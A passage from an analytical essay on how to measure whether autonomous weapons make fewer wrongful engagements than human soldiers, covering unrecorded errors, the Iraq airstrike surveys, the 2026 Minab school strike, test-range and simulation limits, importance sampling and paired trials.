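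Past error rates still have some value. A record from a real war is better than one from a test range in one respect, because an enemy was trying to fool the weapon. But it covers only the tricks the enemy had thought of by then.

### When a software update voids the record

If a weapon's makers retrain its software to recognize striped trucks, the old version's record may no longer apply. Jang argues that the same problem affects robotaxis, because a software release can change the risk for a whole fleet at once, while the population of human drivers changes gradually. Public data are little help in measuring this effect. The crash reports Jang studied named only three software versions, and about 99% of the reports named the same one.

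Waymo could restart its safety record after a major update, because it would probably need less than a month of driving to show a 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes.

A smaller advantage would take much longer to show. Even if every Hornet munition chose its own target, Ukraine would need more than four months of attacks to show a 20% improvement on a human error rate of one in 100. If the makers retrained the software every month, they would replace each version before anyone could show an improvement that small, though a month would be enough to show a 50% improvement.

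How much of the old record still applies depends on what the update changed. A new battery-management program should not affect target recognition, though the F-22s showed that software can fail in places its designers did not expect. The effects of retraining a neural network are harder to contain, because retraining changes many of the internal numbers the network uses to recognize ordinary trucks and tractors. A network retrained to recognize striped trucks may therefore also classify other vehicles differently, even if its makers did not intend that.

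The makers can check how much an update changes the software's decisions by running the old and new versions on stored images from past engagements. If the two make the same decision in all of 30,000 independent cases, the zero-failure bound gives 95% confidence that they differ in fewer than one case in 10,000. In similar conditions, the error rate can't have risen by more than that, so nearly all of the old record still applies. If they disagree in 600 cases, somebody has to find out which version was right in each. Some disagreement is likely after retraining, since the point was to change the software's decisions. The makers also can't use stored images to test how the software handles paint that Russia has not yet tried.

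A weapon's record can also stop predicting its accuracy when the software stays the same. Colijn and Podar (2025) warn in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that accuracy falls when a war changes the surroundings or armies change their uniforms, and the software is not retrained. They give no measurements, so it isn't clear how quickly this happens. An error rate should at least come with a date, a software version, and a description of where the weapon was used and against whom.

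### Soldiers change too

Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that human records also go out of date. Armies rotate their units, so the soldiers behind last year's error rate may not be the ones fighting this year, and troops who fought in a desert may next fight in a city.

People also fall for tricks. In January 2025, Maurin was working in a Ukrainian command post near Pokrovsk and made a radio call pretending to be in a trench that Russian forces might have taken. The Russians were listening, and two minutes later soldiers came out of a bunker to check, revealing that they held the position. Maurin now sells decoys, and he acknowledges that he has not observed the effect he proposes they have on automated classifiers.

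Much of the deception in Ukraine is still aimed at human drone operators. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* describes dummy weapons that Russian troops leave in plain view near hidden real ones. *Без права на ошибку* (2026), in the Russian state newspaper Российская газета, describes an operator who sees several apparent targets on a screen and knows that only two are real. The others are heat sources, fake transmitters and a plywood and canvas dummy. A state newspaper has little reason to report when operators choose wrongly.

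No army can promise that its soldiers' record will hold in every future war, so it would be unfair to demand that of a machine. But this doesn't show that machines are better. Comparing them with people requires a reliable error rate for each, and if the human rate also goes out of date, there is even less to compare the machine with.

People do have an advantage over machines in that their errors vary more, since a trick that deceives one crew may not deceive the next. Their errors are still not fully independent, because crews share training, orders and intelligence. The Patriot crews, for example, shared a habit of trusting the system. If 1,300 crews carried out ten attacks each, and the outcomes of each crew's attacks had a correlation of 0.05, the 13,000 attacks would provide as much evidence as about 9,000 independent ones. For detecting a fault that affects every copy of a program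 on the same day, 13,000 attacks by machines over 38 days would provide only as much evidence as 38 independent ones.

People can also notice that something makes no sense. Scharre recounts how an American crew over Serbia in 1999 was steering a weapon towards a suspected radar when the outline of a church appeared on the screen. Three seconds before impact, they decided to steer it into an empty field. We can't infer from one case how often people do this.

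Shared software also lets engineers correct a known fault in every weapon with one update, which is much quicker than retraining thousands of soldiers. But each correction creates a new version with little or no combat record.

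## Unrecorded errors and the missing human baseline

The engagement numbers so far are based on the assumption that someone discovers every wrongful engagement. Many go unnoticed in war. A soldier may always believe that the farmer he shot was a fighter, and the farmer's family may have nobody to report it to. The detection probability is the share of wrongful engagements that someone recognizes and records as wrongful.

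### How missing errors distort the comparison

Suppose again that people err once in 100 engagements and a machine makes 20% fewer errors. Showing this takes about 14,400 engagements, in which people would make 144 errors, if every error is recorded. If investigators record only one error in ten, for people and machines alike, they would record about 14 of those 144 and would need about 144,000 engagements to show the same improvement. In a campaign of 13,000 strikes, like the American one against Iran, the smallest improvement they could detect would rise from 21% to 64%.

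A clean record is also weaker evidence when some errors go unrecorded. If every error were recorded, 300 engagements without one would put the error rate below one in 100. If investigators find only one error in ten, the same record only puts the rate below one in ten.

Low detection on both sides makes the test expensive, but the answer is still right on average. Unequal detection makes it wrong. If *T* is the machine's true error rate divided by the human one, and *d*ₘ and *d*ₕ are the detection probabilities for machine and human errors, the ratio that investigators see is:

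*R* = *T* × (*d*ₘ / *d*ₕ)

| Machine's true errors, compared with people's | If its errors are half as likely to be recorded | If equally likely | If twice as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% more | 25% fewer | 50% more | three times as many |
| The same | 50% fewer | the same | twice as many |
| 20% fewer | 60% fewer | 20% fewer | 60% more |
| 50% fewer | 75% fewer | 50% fewer | the same |

Collecting more data doesn't correct for unrecorded errors, and it can make a wrong conclusion more likely. Suppose people and a machine both err once in 100 engagements, but investigators find every human error and only half of the machine's. The machine is no safer than people, so a sound test would pass it no more than 5% of the time. Instead it passes 29% of the time with 500 engagements, 79% with 2,000, and almost always with 10,000. The 95% confidence level protects only against chance, not against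 unrecorded errors.

A tester can still draw some conclusions by setting limits on how likely machine errors are to be recorded relative to human ones. If machine errors are at least half as likely to be recorded, any recorded reduction of more than 50% reflects a real improvement. An 82% recorded reduction, like Waymo's in injury crashes, would then mean a real reduction of at least 64%. A recorded reduction of 20% would not show a real improvement, however many engagements it was based on.

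On American roads this problem is manageable, because researchers can correct for unreported crashes. Nobody has a comparable estimate for the battlefield.

### After the link is lost

Errors may be hardest to detect where armies most want autonomy. A weapon that chooses its own targets is especially useful far behind enemy lines or where jamming cuts the radio link, but the jamming that stops a pilot from steering also stops the video from coming back. A drone that explodes on impact destroys any data stored on board, and the enemy usually holds the ground where it fell. If pilots flew whenever the link held and software took over whenever it failed, the army would have video of the pilots' mistakes but very little of the software's.

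A soldier at a checkpoint who fires on a car will often find out within minutes who was in it.

Machines' errors could also be recorded much more completely than people's. A weapon can store every image it took and every score it gave, including when it held fire, and a second drone can film the attack from a distance. Better records could therefore bias the comparison against the machine. As the table shows, a machine that makes 20% fewer errors than people would appear to make 60% more if its errors were twice as likely to be recorded.

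An autonomous weapon's log records what the software identified the target as. If the software mistook a farmer's van for a military truck, the log will show a destroyed military truck, and the strike will count as a success until someone who knows enough to spot the mistake reviews the images. People also misidentify targets in images. In September 2015, the American-led coalition against Islamic State bombed the home of Basim Razzo in Iraq and his brother's house next door, killing Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. Planners had filmed the site with drones and mistaken it for an Islamic State headquarters. The coalition later posted its video of the strike online and described the target as a car bomb factory.

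### One strike in 157, or one in five

The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated Razzo's case for The New York Times Magazine as part of a survey of airstrikes in northern Iraq. In Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), they call it the coalition's best case, because the planners had weeks to check and a headquarters required unusually strong intelligence.

The coalition recorded civilian deaths in 89 of its more than 14,000 airstrikes in Iraq, or about one in 157 (Democracy Now!, 2017). It counted civilian deaths mostly from video and its internal strike records, according to The Week's *America-led airstrikes are killing a staggering number of Iraqi civilians*.

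Khan and Gopal visited nearly 150 bombing sites between April 2016 and June 2017, according to Common Dreams (2017), and their systematic sample consisted of 103 airstrikes. In three areas that Iraqi forces had retaken, they went from house to house, using before-and-after satellite images to make sure they missed no destroyed building. They left out houses that neighbours had demolished in revenge after Islamic State fled. They interviewed hundreds of witnesses, dug through rubble for bomb fragments and signs of Islamic State use, and checked every reported civilian death with health officials, security forces or local administrators.

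About one in five of the 103 strikes had killed civilians, 75 people in all. This is 31 times the official rate.

Chance can't explain the gap. With 103 strikes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 29%, and even 13% is twenty times the official figure. Correlation between strikes in the same town could widen the interval, but hardly enough to reach the official figure.

A better objection is that the survey covered populated areas, while the official total covers the whole country, including bombs that fell where nobody lived. Khan and Gopal think any geographic bias made their rate too low. Their sample left out west Mosul, where the fighting was worse, and a friendly tribe gave the coalition unusually good informants in the area they surveyed. They also couldn't count the dead children of Islamic State members, because those families had fled or were in camps.

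Looking only at local records avoids much of this argument. The coalition's daily summaries listed about 450 strikes "near Qayyarah", the district around one of the surveyed towns. The coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in two cases there, and later changed one to an injury. It had acknowledged none of the 75 deaths in the sample.

If the coalition carried out all of the roughly twenty deadly strikes, its failure to acknowledge any of them would put the detection probability below about 14%. Some of the strikes may have been the Iraqi air force's, in which case this limit should be higher. But 21 of the deaths came from strikes within 50 metres of a location in the coalition's logs, and the coalition had acknowledged none of those deaths either.

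Not all of these strikes were wrongful engagements, since some probably killed Islamic State fighters along with the family next door.

### The Patriots of 1991

Poor records can also make it hard to tell whether a weapon hit its target. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot batteries fired at Iraqi Scud missiles, and the Army's project manager for the Patriot later put its success rate at 70%. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, spent much of 1992 trying to check that figure.

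GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) concluded that nobody could know how well the Patriots did because the Army had not collected performance data. The report found strong evidence of success for about 9% of engagements, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it. The evidence was weaker for another 16%. For example, radar data might show that a Patriot had come close to a Scud, or investigators might have found no damage on the ground. Finding no damage was weak evidence because investigators had searched some areas more thoroughly than others, and a Scud could miss a city without being intercepted. In testimony that April, GAO had already found that two main documents behind the 70% figure did not support it.

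The 9% includes only the successes backed by good evidence, so the Patriot's true success rate could have been much higher. A professor of national security policy, however, concluded from 140 television videos that the Patriots had destroyed no Scud warheads. Experts told GAO that the videos were unreliable for judging this, partly because they lacked depth and the image quality was poor. Informed estimates of one weapon's success in one war therefore ranged from zero to 70%, and by then it was too late to collect the data that would have settled the question.

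GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that many claims by manufacturers and the Pentagon about other weapons used in the same war as the Patriot, including stealth aircraft, Tomahawk missiles and laser-guided bombs, were overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify. The people who kept the records had reasons to want the weapons to look good, and the makers and buyers of autonomous weapons will too.

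### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the death toll at 168.

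Within two weeks, a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible, according to people briefed on it (The New York Times, 2026). The building had once belonged to the naval base next door. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and later satellite images showed a sports field painted on the asphalt. Officers set the missile's coordinates using American intelligence data that still labelled the building a military target.

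Later reports suggest that several chances to catch the mistake were missed. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst had flagged the changes at the site in 2019, but that the systems involved did not share the note. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, although the targeting platform displayed the alerts.

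The UN mission concluded in September that the school was the intended point of impact and that a stray missile could not explain the damage. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's finding that the United States acted with "the requisite mental element of recklessness". The US government rejected the report.

Accounts of AI's role differ. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, which looked like a familiar human error. In October, according to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources said that the Maven Smart System had included the school among the sites it recommended for attack, and that some staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site. Both accounts could be true if the software passed on an old human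 mistake and people checked it less carefully because it came from the software. Neither account describes software ordering or carrying out the attack.

Minab was therefore a wrongful engagement by people working with software. An autonomous weapon that only had to find a building at given coordinates would have hit the same school. In Technology and Society, Cummings describes an earlier case, in which an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates. The intended target, a warehouse, was about 500 yards away. If the human baseline includes mistakes in target lists, it isn't a fair standard for a machine that only strikes the targets it is given.

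Minab should have been among the easiest errors of the war to record. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the US military had evidence almost immediately that missiles had struck the school site. More than 120 days later, there was no final accounting. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had still not published its findings, and Bloomberg had reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections.

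On the day of the Minab strike, another attack killed 22 civilians at and around a sports complex in Lamerd. The UN mission attributes it to American missiles, but U.S. Central Command denies responsibility, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The number of American errors that day would be two based on the UN findings, but zero if we counted only errors the government had formally accepted by October.

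A mistaken strike on one man in a field is far less likely to be recorded than one that kills many people, so the recorded errors will tend to be the deadliest ones. If a machine made many small errors and people made a few large ones, the machine could look safer in the record even if investigators were honest.

### What is known about human error rates

The available figures range widely, mostly because they measure different things.

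| Who | Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition in Iraq, official data | 1 in 157 strikes (0.6%) | Strikes acknowledged to have killed civilians |
| Airstrikes in northern Iraq, Khan and Gopal's survey | 1 in 5 strikes (13–29%) | Strikes found to have killed civilians |
| American Patriot crews and their software, 2003 | 2 in 11 engagements (2–52%) | Wrongful engagements |
| American military analysts | 16% of identifications | Objects identified incorrectly, without any attack |

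The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The last row comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time and less than 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These figures at least compare people with software, and the people were more accurate. But the software has had years to improve since then, and a wrong identification isn't the same as a wrongful engagement, since an analyst who overlooks a tank makes an error that harms no civilian.

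None of these figures gives the rate of wrongful engagements for people choosing targets by themselves. For the air war in Iraq, a rough estimate is possible if mistaken identity caused about half of the strikes that killed civilians, as it did in Afghanistan. The official data would then imply one wrongful strike in about 310, and the ground survey would imply one in ten.

If a machine makes one wrongful strike in 100, its error rate is three times the human rate by the first figure and a tenth of it by the second. The sample needed to show a 20% improvement also depends on which figure is right, and ranges from about 1,300 strikes to 45,000. Until somebody narrows the range of estimates for human error, collecting more data on machines can't settle whether they are better than people.

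Studies of friendly fire explain errors better than they measure how often errors happen. In 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Cummings writes that one government investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident. To calculate an error rate, one would also need to know how many aircraft the patrols had met and correctly left alone.

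In shoot/don't-shoot experiments, people see armed and unarmed figures and must quickly decide whether to fire. Psychologists can count every error and know exactly how many decisions people made. But the experimenter chooses how many figures are armed, how clearly they appear and how long people have to decide, and each choice changes the error rate. Such an experiment can show whether one group judges those pictures better than another, but its error rate doesn't apply to combat in a village at night.

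### Why a baseline does not travel

Even a good human baseline from one campaign could be misleading in the next. The danger to civilians varied greatly from place to place even within the small part of one war that Khan and Gopal surveyed. In the town of Shura, Khan saw enormous destruction but few signs of civilian deaths, because most people had left before the bombing. An autonomous weapon used there would look very safe compared with pilots who had bombed a crowded city.

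The human baseline also depends on orders. In December 2016, the coalition allowed commanders closer to the fighting to call in airstrikes. Gopal told Airwars that within 15 days the difference in the number of cases in east Mosul was "like night and day". He thought the new rule was responsible because the battle for west Mosul had not yet begun, though the pace of strikes may also have changed. If he is right, a baseline from November was out of date by January, even though the same air forces were fighting in the same city.

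The share of errors that investigators find also changes from war to war. They will find more where more people have phones and satellites take more pictures. An autonomous weapon used in such a war could make no more mistakes than people did in 2016 and still have more recorded errors.

This is a good reason to measure people and machines in the same campaign, under the same orders and with the same investigators. Cummings's demand that autonomous weapons outperform people "in similar circumstances" would require a comparison like this.

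### What ground surveys and video can repair

An army could investigate a random sample of its strikes, whether or not anyone had complained about them. Comparing the results with its ordinary records would show what share of errors those records miss. To measure an error rate of one in five to within 20% of the true value, investigators would need to visit about 380 strikes. For a rate of one in 100, they would need to visit about 9,500, and it is hard to imagine them investigating that many house to house.

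Comparing two independent lists of errors can be a cheaper way to estimate the total. Suppose an army's reviewers record 40 wrongful strikes and an outside group records 50, with 20 on both lists. The army found 20 of the outside group's 50, so it detects about 40% of wrongful strikes, and its 40 recorded errors suggest a true total of about 100. This works only if being on one list doesn't make a strike more likely to be on the other. But both lists will probably include a strike on an apartment block and miss one that killed a lone farmer, so the estimate will be too low.

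Neither method helps much where investigators can't go. Khan and Gopal could start only after Iraqi forces had retaken the towns, and Ukraine's investigators can't go door to door behind Russian lines. Witnesses also move away, and survivors may have good reasons to hide that a dead relative was a fighter.

Video can record attacks in places that investigators can't reach. The footage that Ukrainian crews submit is good evidence that an attack happened and often shows what kind of object they hit. It is weaker evidence of whether a man in dark clothes was a soldier, and crews have no reason to submit footage of their mistakes.

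Ukraine could fix part of this problem by collecting footage of every launch, including failures, and having reviewers judge a random sample without knowing whether a person or software chose the target. Where the footage was equally good, reviewers would be as likely to detect a person's error as a software error.

The launches without footage would still leave the error rate uncertain. Suppose an autonomous weapon makes 1,000 attacks, and reviewers have video of 900 and find nine wrongful ones. The error rate in the filmed attacks is 1%. If the other 100 attacks were all correct, the overall rate is 0.9%, and if they were all wrongful, it is 10.9%. The true rate is probably much closer to 0.9%, but the unfilmed attacks are the ones in which the link failed, and the weapon may have made errors at a different rate in those conditions.

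## Evidence from test ranges, simulation and paired trials

An army that can't find out what its weapons hit in combat can test them on cases where it already knows which objects are targets. On a test range, testers place every truck and dummy themselves, and in a simulation, the program records what each object is. An army can also collect recorded scenes, check what they show, and have a soldier and a machine judge the same ones. Testers can count errors with all of these methods, but inferring an error rate in war from those counts takes further argument.

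### Test ranges

On a range, testers can use the actual weapon and its sensors. They can jam its radio link, paint trucks with stripes, park a dummy tank among real ones and stage cases that would be too dangerous with real people. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of a Tesla against a dummy car and a dummy child, each mounted on a robot platform low enough for the Tesla to drive over. The Tesla passed all ten trials, though ten passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

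It is harder to say what a range leaves out. The M85, an Israeli bomblet, shows how far the results of a careful test can be from the results in war, because people have counted how many failed to explode both on a range and on a battlefield. An artillery shell scatters 49 M85s over a target, where each should explode on impact. If one doesn't, a self-destruct mechanism should set it off. The M85 does not select targets, so it isn't an autonomous weapon and its duds aren't wrongful engagements.

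*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compared how often M85 bomblets failed to explode in a test and in combat. In September 2006, the Norwegian army fired 192 shells onto a flat gravel field with sensors that recorded every explosion. Of the 9,408 bomblets, 104 (1.11%) failed. Israel had fired M85s into southern Lebanon that summer. At three sites there, investigators found enough evidence to work out how many shells had landed and how many bomblets had failed. The failure rates were at least 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%.

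Chance can't explain the difference between the failure rates in the Norwegian test and in Lebanon. The test's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9% to 1.3%, and a true rate of 10% would have left about 940 duds on the gravel instead of 104. The test was large enough to measure the failure rate on that field precisely, but the rate in Lebanon was about nine times higher.

A better objection is that clearance teams knew about the Lebanese sites only because somebody had found duds there, as King and colleagues acknowledge. At the Norwegian failure rate, 42% of shells would leave at least one dud, and the average failure rate among those shells would be 2.6%. Looking only at places with duds could more than double the apparent rate, but the result would still be far below 10%. The bias would be larger if people were more likely to report places with many duds. At another site, a mine-clearance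 group estimated a failure rate of 1.5% to 3%, though it expected a full search to find more duds. But King and colleagues left out shells that failed to open properly, and including them would have raised the Lebanese failure rates.

The gravel explains part of the difference. Bomblets usually explode when they hit hard ground, so the self-destruct mechanism rarely has to work. The Norwegian trial used 9,408 bomblets but tested the mechanism only 35 times, and it failed in nine of those cases.

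The bomblets' failure rate also rose with the propellant charge, from 0.92% with four modules to 1.47% with five, because faster shells spin harder and put more stress on the bomblets. Israel has guns that can take a sixth module, which Norway's could not. The published failure rate of 1.11% was an average that depended on Norway's choice to fire two-thirds of the shells with the smaller charge. The bomblets in Lebanon were also six or seven years older. Other conditions in Lebanon favored the bomblets, since the ground was mostly hard and the gun crews were under little stress.

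Norwegian People's Aid, a campaign group that helped produce the original study, republished it in 2025. Its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) argues that no newer bomblet changes the main conclusions. The group opposes cluster weapons, but Norway's defence research establishment also helped produce the original findings.

We can't estimate from one bomblet how much worse an autonomous weapon would perform in war than on a range. But if a machine made 80% fewer errors than soldiers on a range, and its errors rose ninefold in war while theirs stayed the same, it would make 80% more errors than they do. The soldiers' errors might rise too, since soldiers on a range aren't under fire.

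A good test result can also make people less careful. When British forces used the M85 in Iraq in 2003, their commanders assumed a failure rate of 0.74%. King and colleagues cite Human Rights Watch's view that the promise of a low rate made the British less careful with it.

### Failures that nobody thought to stage

Testers knew that bomblets might fail on soft ground, but some failures are unexpected. Cummings sorted 2023 reports of self-driving car crashes in San Francisco into four types. About half were rear-end crashes, which she attributes to the cars detecting obstacles that weren't there. In another third, another road user did something the software had not predicted. In the rest, the cars missed an object (10%) or planned badly (7%). According to Cummings, developers had anticipated only these last two types, which made up about one crash in six.

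A crash in late 2023 shows why the others were hard to anticipate. A human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then pulled over to the curb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. It had no sensors to detect anything beneath it, and its software had lost track of her. Testers routinely put dummies in front of cars, but a test with a dummy under a car that has just stopped is harder to think of.

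Cummings concludes that armies need physical test ranges and that testing only in simulation could be catastrophic. Her evidence seems to show that ranges could miss failures too. The unexpected crashes happened on public roads, among drivers whom no tester had instructed, and a range would have revealed them only if testers had created the right conditions by design or by luck. Weapons would meet similarly uncontrolled conditions in war, so some of their failures might first appear there.

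Developers may also avoid testing a weapon in conditions where it fails. Wood (2023) argues in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* that failures during testing are useful and that punishing developers for them encourages concealment. His example is the F-22 fighter, whose computers crashed at the international date line. If its makers had known about the fault and feared a public outcry, they could have kept the aircraft away from the line. An error-free test record would then have shown little more than where the aircraft had flown.

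Wood is right that tests should look for failures, but a test that finds them well may not accurately measure how often they happen. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) make this point about self-driving cars in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*. Testers choose difficult cases to find faults, but to measure an error rate they need cases in the proportions that the car will meet on the road.

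The number of faults that testers fix is also a poor guide to safety. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation, on average. A tester could fix dozens of these and leave the system hardly any safer.

### Simulating dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling allows testers to concentrate on difficult cases and still estimate an overall error rate. They simulate dangerous cases more often than they really occur, then give each error less weight to compensate. The weight is:

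*w* = how often the case really occurs / how often the testers simulate it

The estimated error rate is the sum of the weights of all runs that end in an error, divided by the number of runs.

Suppose a civilian bus is near the target in one engagement in 1,000, and the weapon attacks the bus in 10% of those engagements. If it makes no other mistakes, its true error rate is one in 10,000. Measuring that rate to within 20% by ordinary simulation would take about 960,000 runs, nearly all of them without a bus.

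A tester who puts a bus in half the runs needs only 2,000. About 1,000 of them have a bus, and about 100 of those end in an error. Since the bus appears 500 times too often, each error has a weight of 0.002:

100 × 0.002 / 2,000 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

The answer is the same and about as precise, with nearly 500 times fewer runs.

But the estimate depends on the tester knowing how often buses appear. If they actually appear in one engagement in 200, the weapon's error rate is five times the estimate, and more runs will not correct it. The tester must also know which situations are likely to cause errors. Each run without a bus has a weight of about 2, so a single error in one of them would raise the estimate from one in 10,000 to 11 in 10,000.

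Feng, Sun and colleagues applied importance sampling to driving in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023). They trained software to control the cars around the one under test. These cars drove normally most of the time, but at chosen moments one might make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. On a simulated two-lane highway, this method measured the crash rate to within 30% in 91,000 tests, about 2,100 times fewer than the 190 million that ordinary simulation needed.

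In the hostile traffic, the car crashed in about three tests per 1,000, compared with 1.6 per 10 million in normal traffic. After weighting, the two methods gave matching crash rates. Feng and colleagues also had a real car drive on test tracks while its software reacted to virtual traffic. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on another, and estimated that ordinary testing would have taken more than 20 million on each.

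They call their results unbiased, meaning that the fast method gives the same answer on average as the slow simulation. This doesn't show that the slow simulation matches real roads. They varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather.

In a later, more direct check by the same University of Michigan group, Liu and colleagues simulated human traffic at a test site and found 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash records. They then put Autoware, an open-source driving program, into this simulated traffic. It crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

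The simulation also revealed a fault that nobody had been looking for. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, Autoware planned a new path and got stuck. Its developers fixed the problem after Liu and colleagues reported it. Simulation can therefore reveal failures that testers don't expect, because many simulated drivers can interact in ways that nobody planned. If Cummings means that it can't, she is too pessimistic. But a simulator can't produce failures from causes it leaves out. Cummings suggests that shadows or a low sun may cause false detections, and a simulator that doesn't model their effect on a camera won't show a car braking for a shadow.

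For weapons, the greatest obstacle is that there is no equivalent of Michigan's crash records. An army could make its simulated civilians and enemies behave plausibly, but it would struggle to show that they led to mistakes as often as real people do, because nobody has measured the real rate well.

### What more runs can't correct

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. A simulator that is easier than reality gives false confidence, and a flawed one can cause false alarms. Researchers have found that different simulators can give conflicting results for the same driver-assistance system. Most of the 235 studies compared data such as camera images, speeds and paths, and only 34 measured safety outcomes such as crashes or near misses.

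Zhao and colleagues separate the simulator's bias from the effects of chance. The effects of chance shrink as testers add simulated runs and real data. Bias is the difference between the true error rate in the simulator and the true error rate in reality, and it stays the same until somebody improves the simulator.

The table shows this for a weapon that errs in 0.5% of simulated engagements, when people are known to err in 1% of real ones. It assumes the simulator may understate the weapon's real error rate by up to 0.6 percentage points. The middle column uses a 95% confidence interval.

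| Simulated engagements | Margin for luck (percentage points) | Highest plausible error rate in war |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 1.54% |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 1.24% |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 1.14% |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 1.11% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.10% |

Even unlimited simulation runs can't show that the weapon is better than people, because the simulator's possible bias is larger than the weapon's apparent advantage. Only better evidence about the simulator can reduce that possible bias.

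Zhao and colleagues give an invented example of how to get such evidence. A car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The testers want 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other, but the data support only 83% confidence. Doubling the simulated runs raises this to 91%, and the testers reach 95% only after improving the simulator. They then run 50,000 scenarios and get a rate of 2.83%, with an interval from about 2.7% to 3.0%.

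That narrow interval applies only to the car in the simulator. If the real rate can differ from the simulated rate by up to two percentage points, it could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 4.8%. Zhao and colleagues accept that a small real sample can't prove a simulator accurate, and they want to combine that sample with prior evidence about how well the simulator was built.

A tolerance of two percentage points would be useless for comparing a human error rate of 1% with a machine's 0.8%. The tolerance would need to be about 0.1 points, and measuring the real error rate that closely would take about 38,000 engagements with known outcomes. An army with that many wouldn't need the simulator, because 14,400 would be enough to compare the machine directly with a known human rate.

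*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for control software. A safety test can need more real data when the gap between simulation and reality is larger or the safety margin in simulation is smaller. Simulation is therefore most useful for showing large differences. If a weapon performs terribly in a simulator that is probably easier than war, it can be rejected without observing 38,000 engagements.

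An army can also check parts of a simulator separately, for example by comparing simulated camera images with real ones. This is much easier than measuring error rates in combat. But Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that making one part more realistic doesn't show that the simulator's results are right. For example, a simulated truck could look exactly like a real one while the simulated people around it behave unrealistically.

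### Paired trials

Putting soldiers in the same simulator wouldn't necessarily make the comparison fair, because slightly artificial images might confuse the software but not the soldiers, or the reverse. Recordings of real scenes avoid this problem. In a paired trial, a person and a machine judge the same cases, so neither gets an easier set. Only the cases where one is right and the other is wrong help show which is better.

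Suppose each case shows a vehicle that is either military or civilian, and that the person is wrong in 1% of cases and the machine in 0.5%. These rates are illustrations, and an error here means any wrong answer. (A trial of wrongful engagements would count only mistakes about civilian vehicles, with the machine set to miss as many military ones as the person.) The number of cases needed is approximately:

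*n* = 6.2 × *D* / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the error rates of the person and the machine, and *D* is the share of cases in which exactly one of them is wrong. As before, 6.2 corresponds to 95% confidence and 80% power.

| How their errors overlap | Cases needed | Only the person wrong | Only the machine wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | about 3,700 | 37 | 18 | 0 |
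| Half of the machine's errors are on cases the person also gets wrong | about 2,500 | 19 | 6 | 6 |
| All of them are | about 1,200 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

If the person and machine were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. In the last row, the machine does better in all six, which would happen by luck only 1.6% of the time. With so few disagreements, the formula slightly underestimates the number of cases needed, which an exact calculation puts at about 1,340.

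If the software's errors and people's errors are independent, a paired trial needs about 3,700 cases, as many as an ordinary comparison needs on each side. Pairing helps most when the same cases fool both, as blurred images might, and less when their weaknesses differ, for example if striped paint fooled only the software.

A paired trial needs only a small sample to detect a large difference in accuracy. In the Pentagon figures published in 2024, analysts were right 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. If both had judged the same images, 25 to 60 images would have been enough to show a difference of that size. Those figures are now out of date, but a new paired trial of current software would cost less than almost any other evidence about weapons.

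### Who knows the right answer

In a paired trial, somebody still has to decide what each image shows. A panel of analysts may make the same mistakes as the person being tested, which can make a more accurate machine look worse than the person. In the example with independent errors, if the panel repeats half of the person's mistakes, the person's recorded error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, because the panel marks those wrong answers as right. The machine's recorded rate rises from 0.5% to about 1%, because the panel marks it wrong when it correctly identifies those same images.

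The bias can also favour the machine. If its makers trained it on images labelled by the same analysts, it may have learned the analysts' mistakes, and the panel will mark those as correct too.

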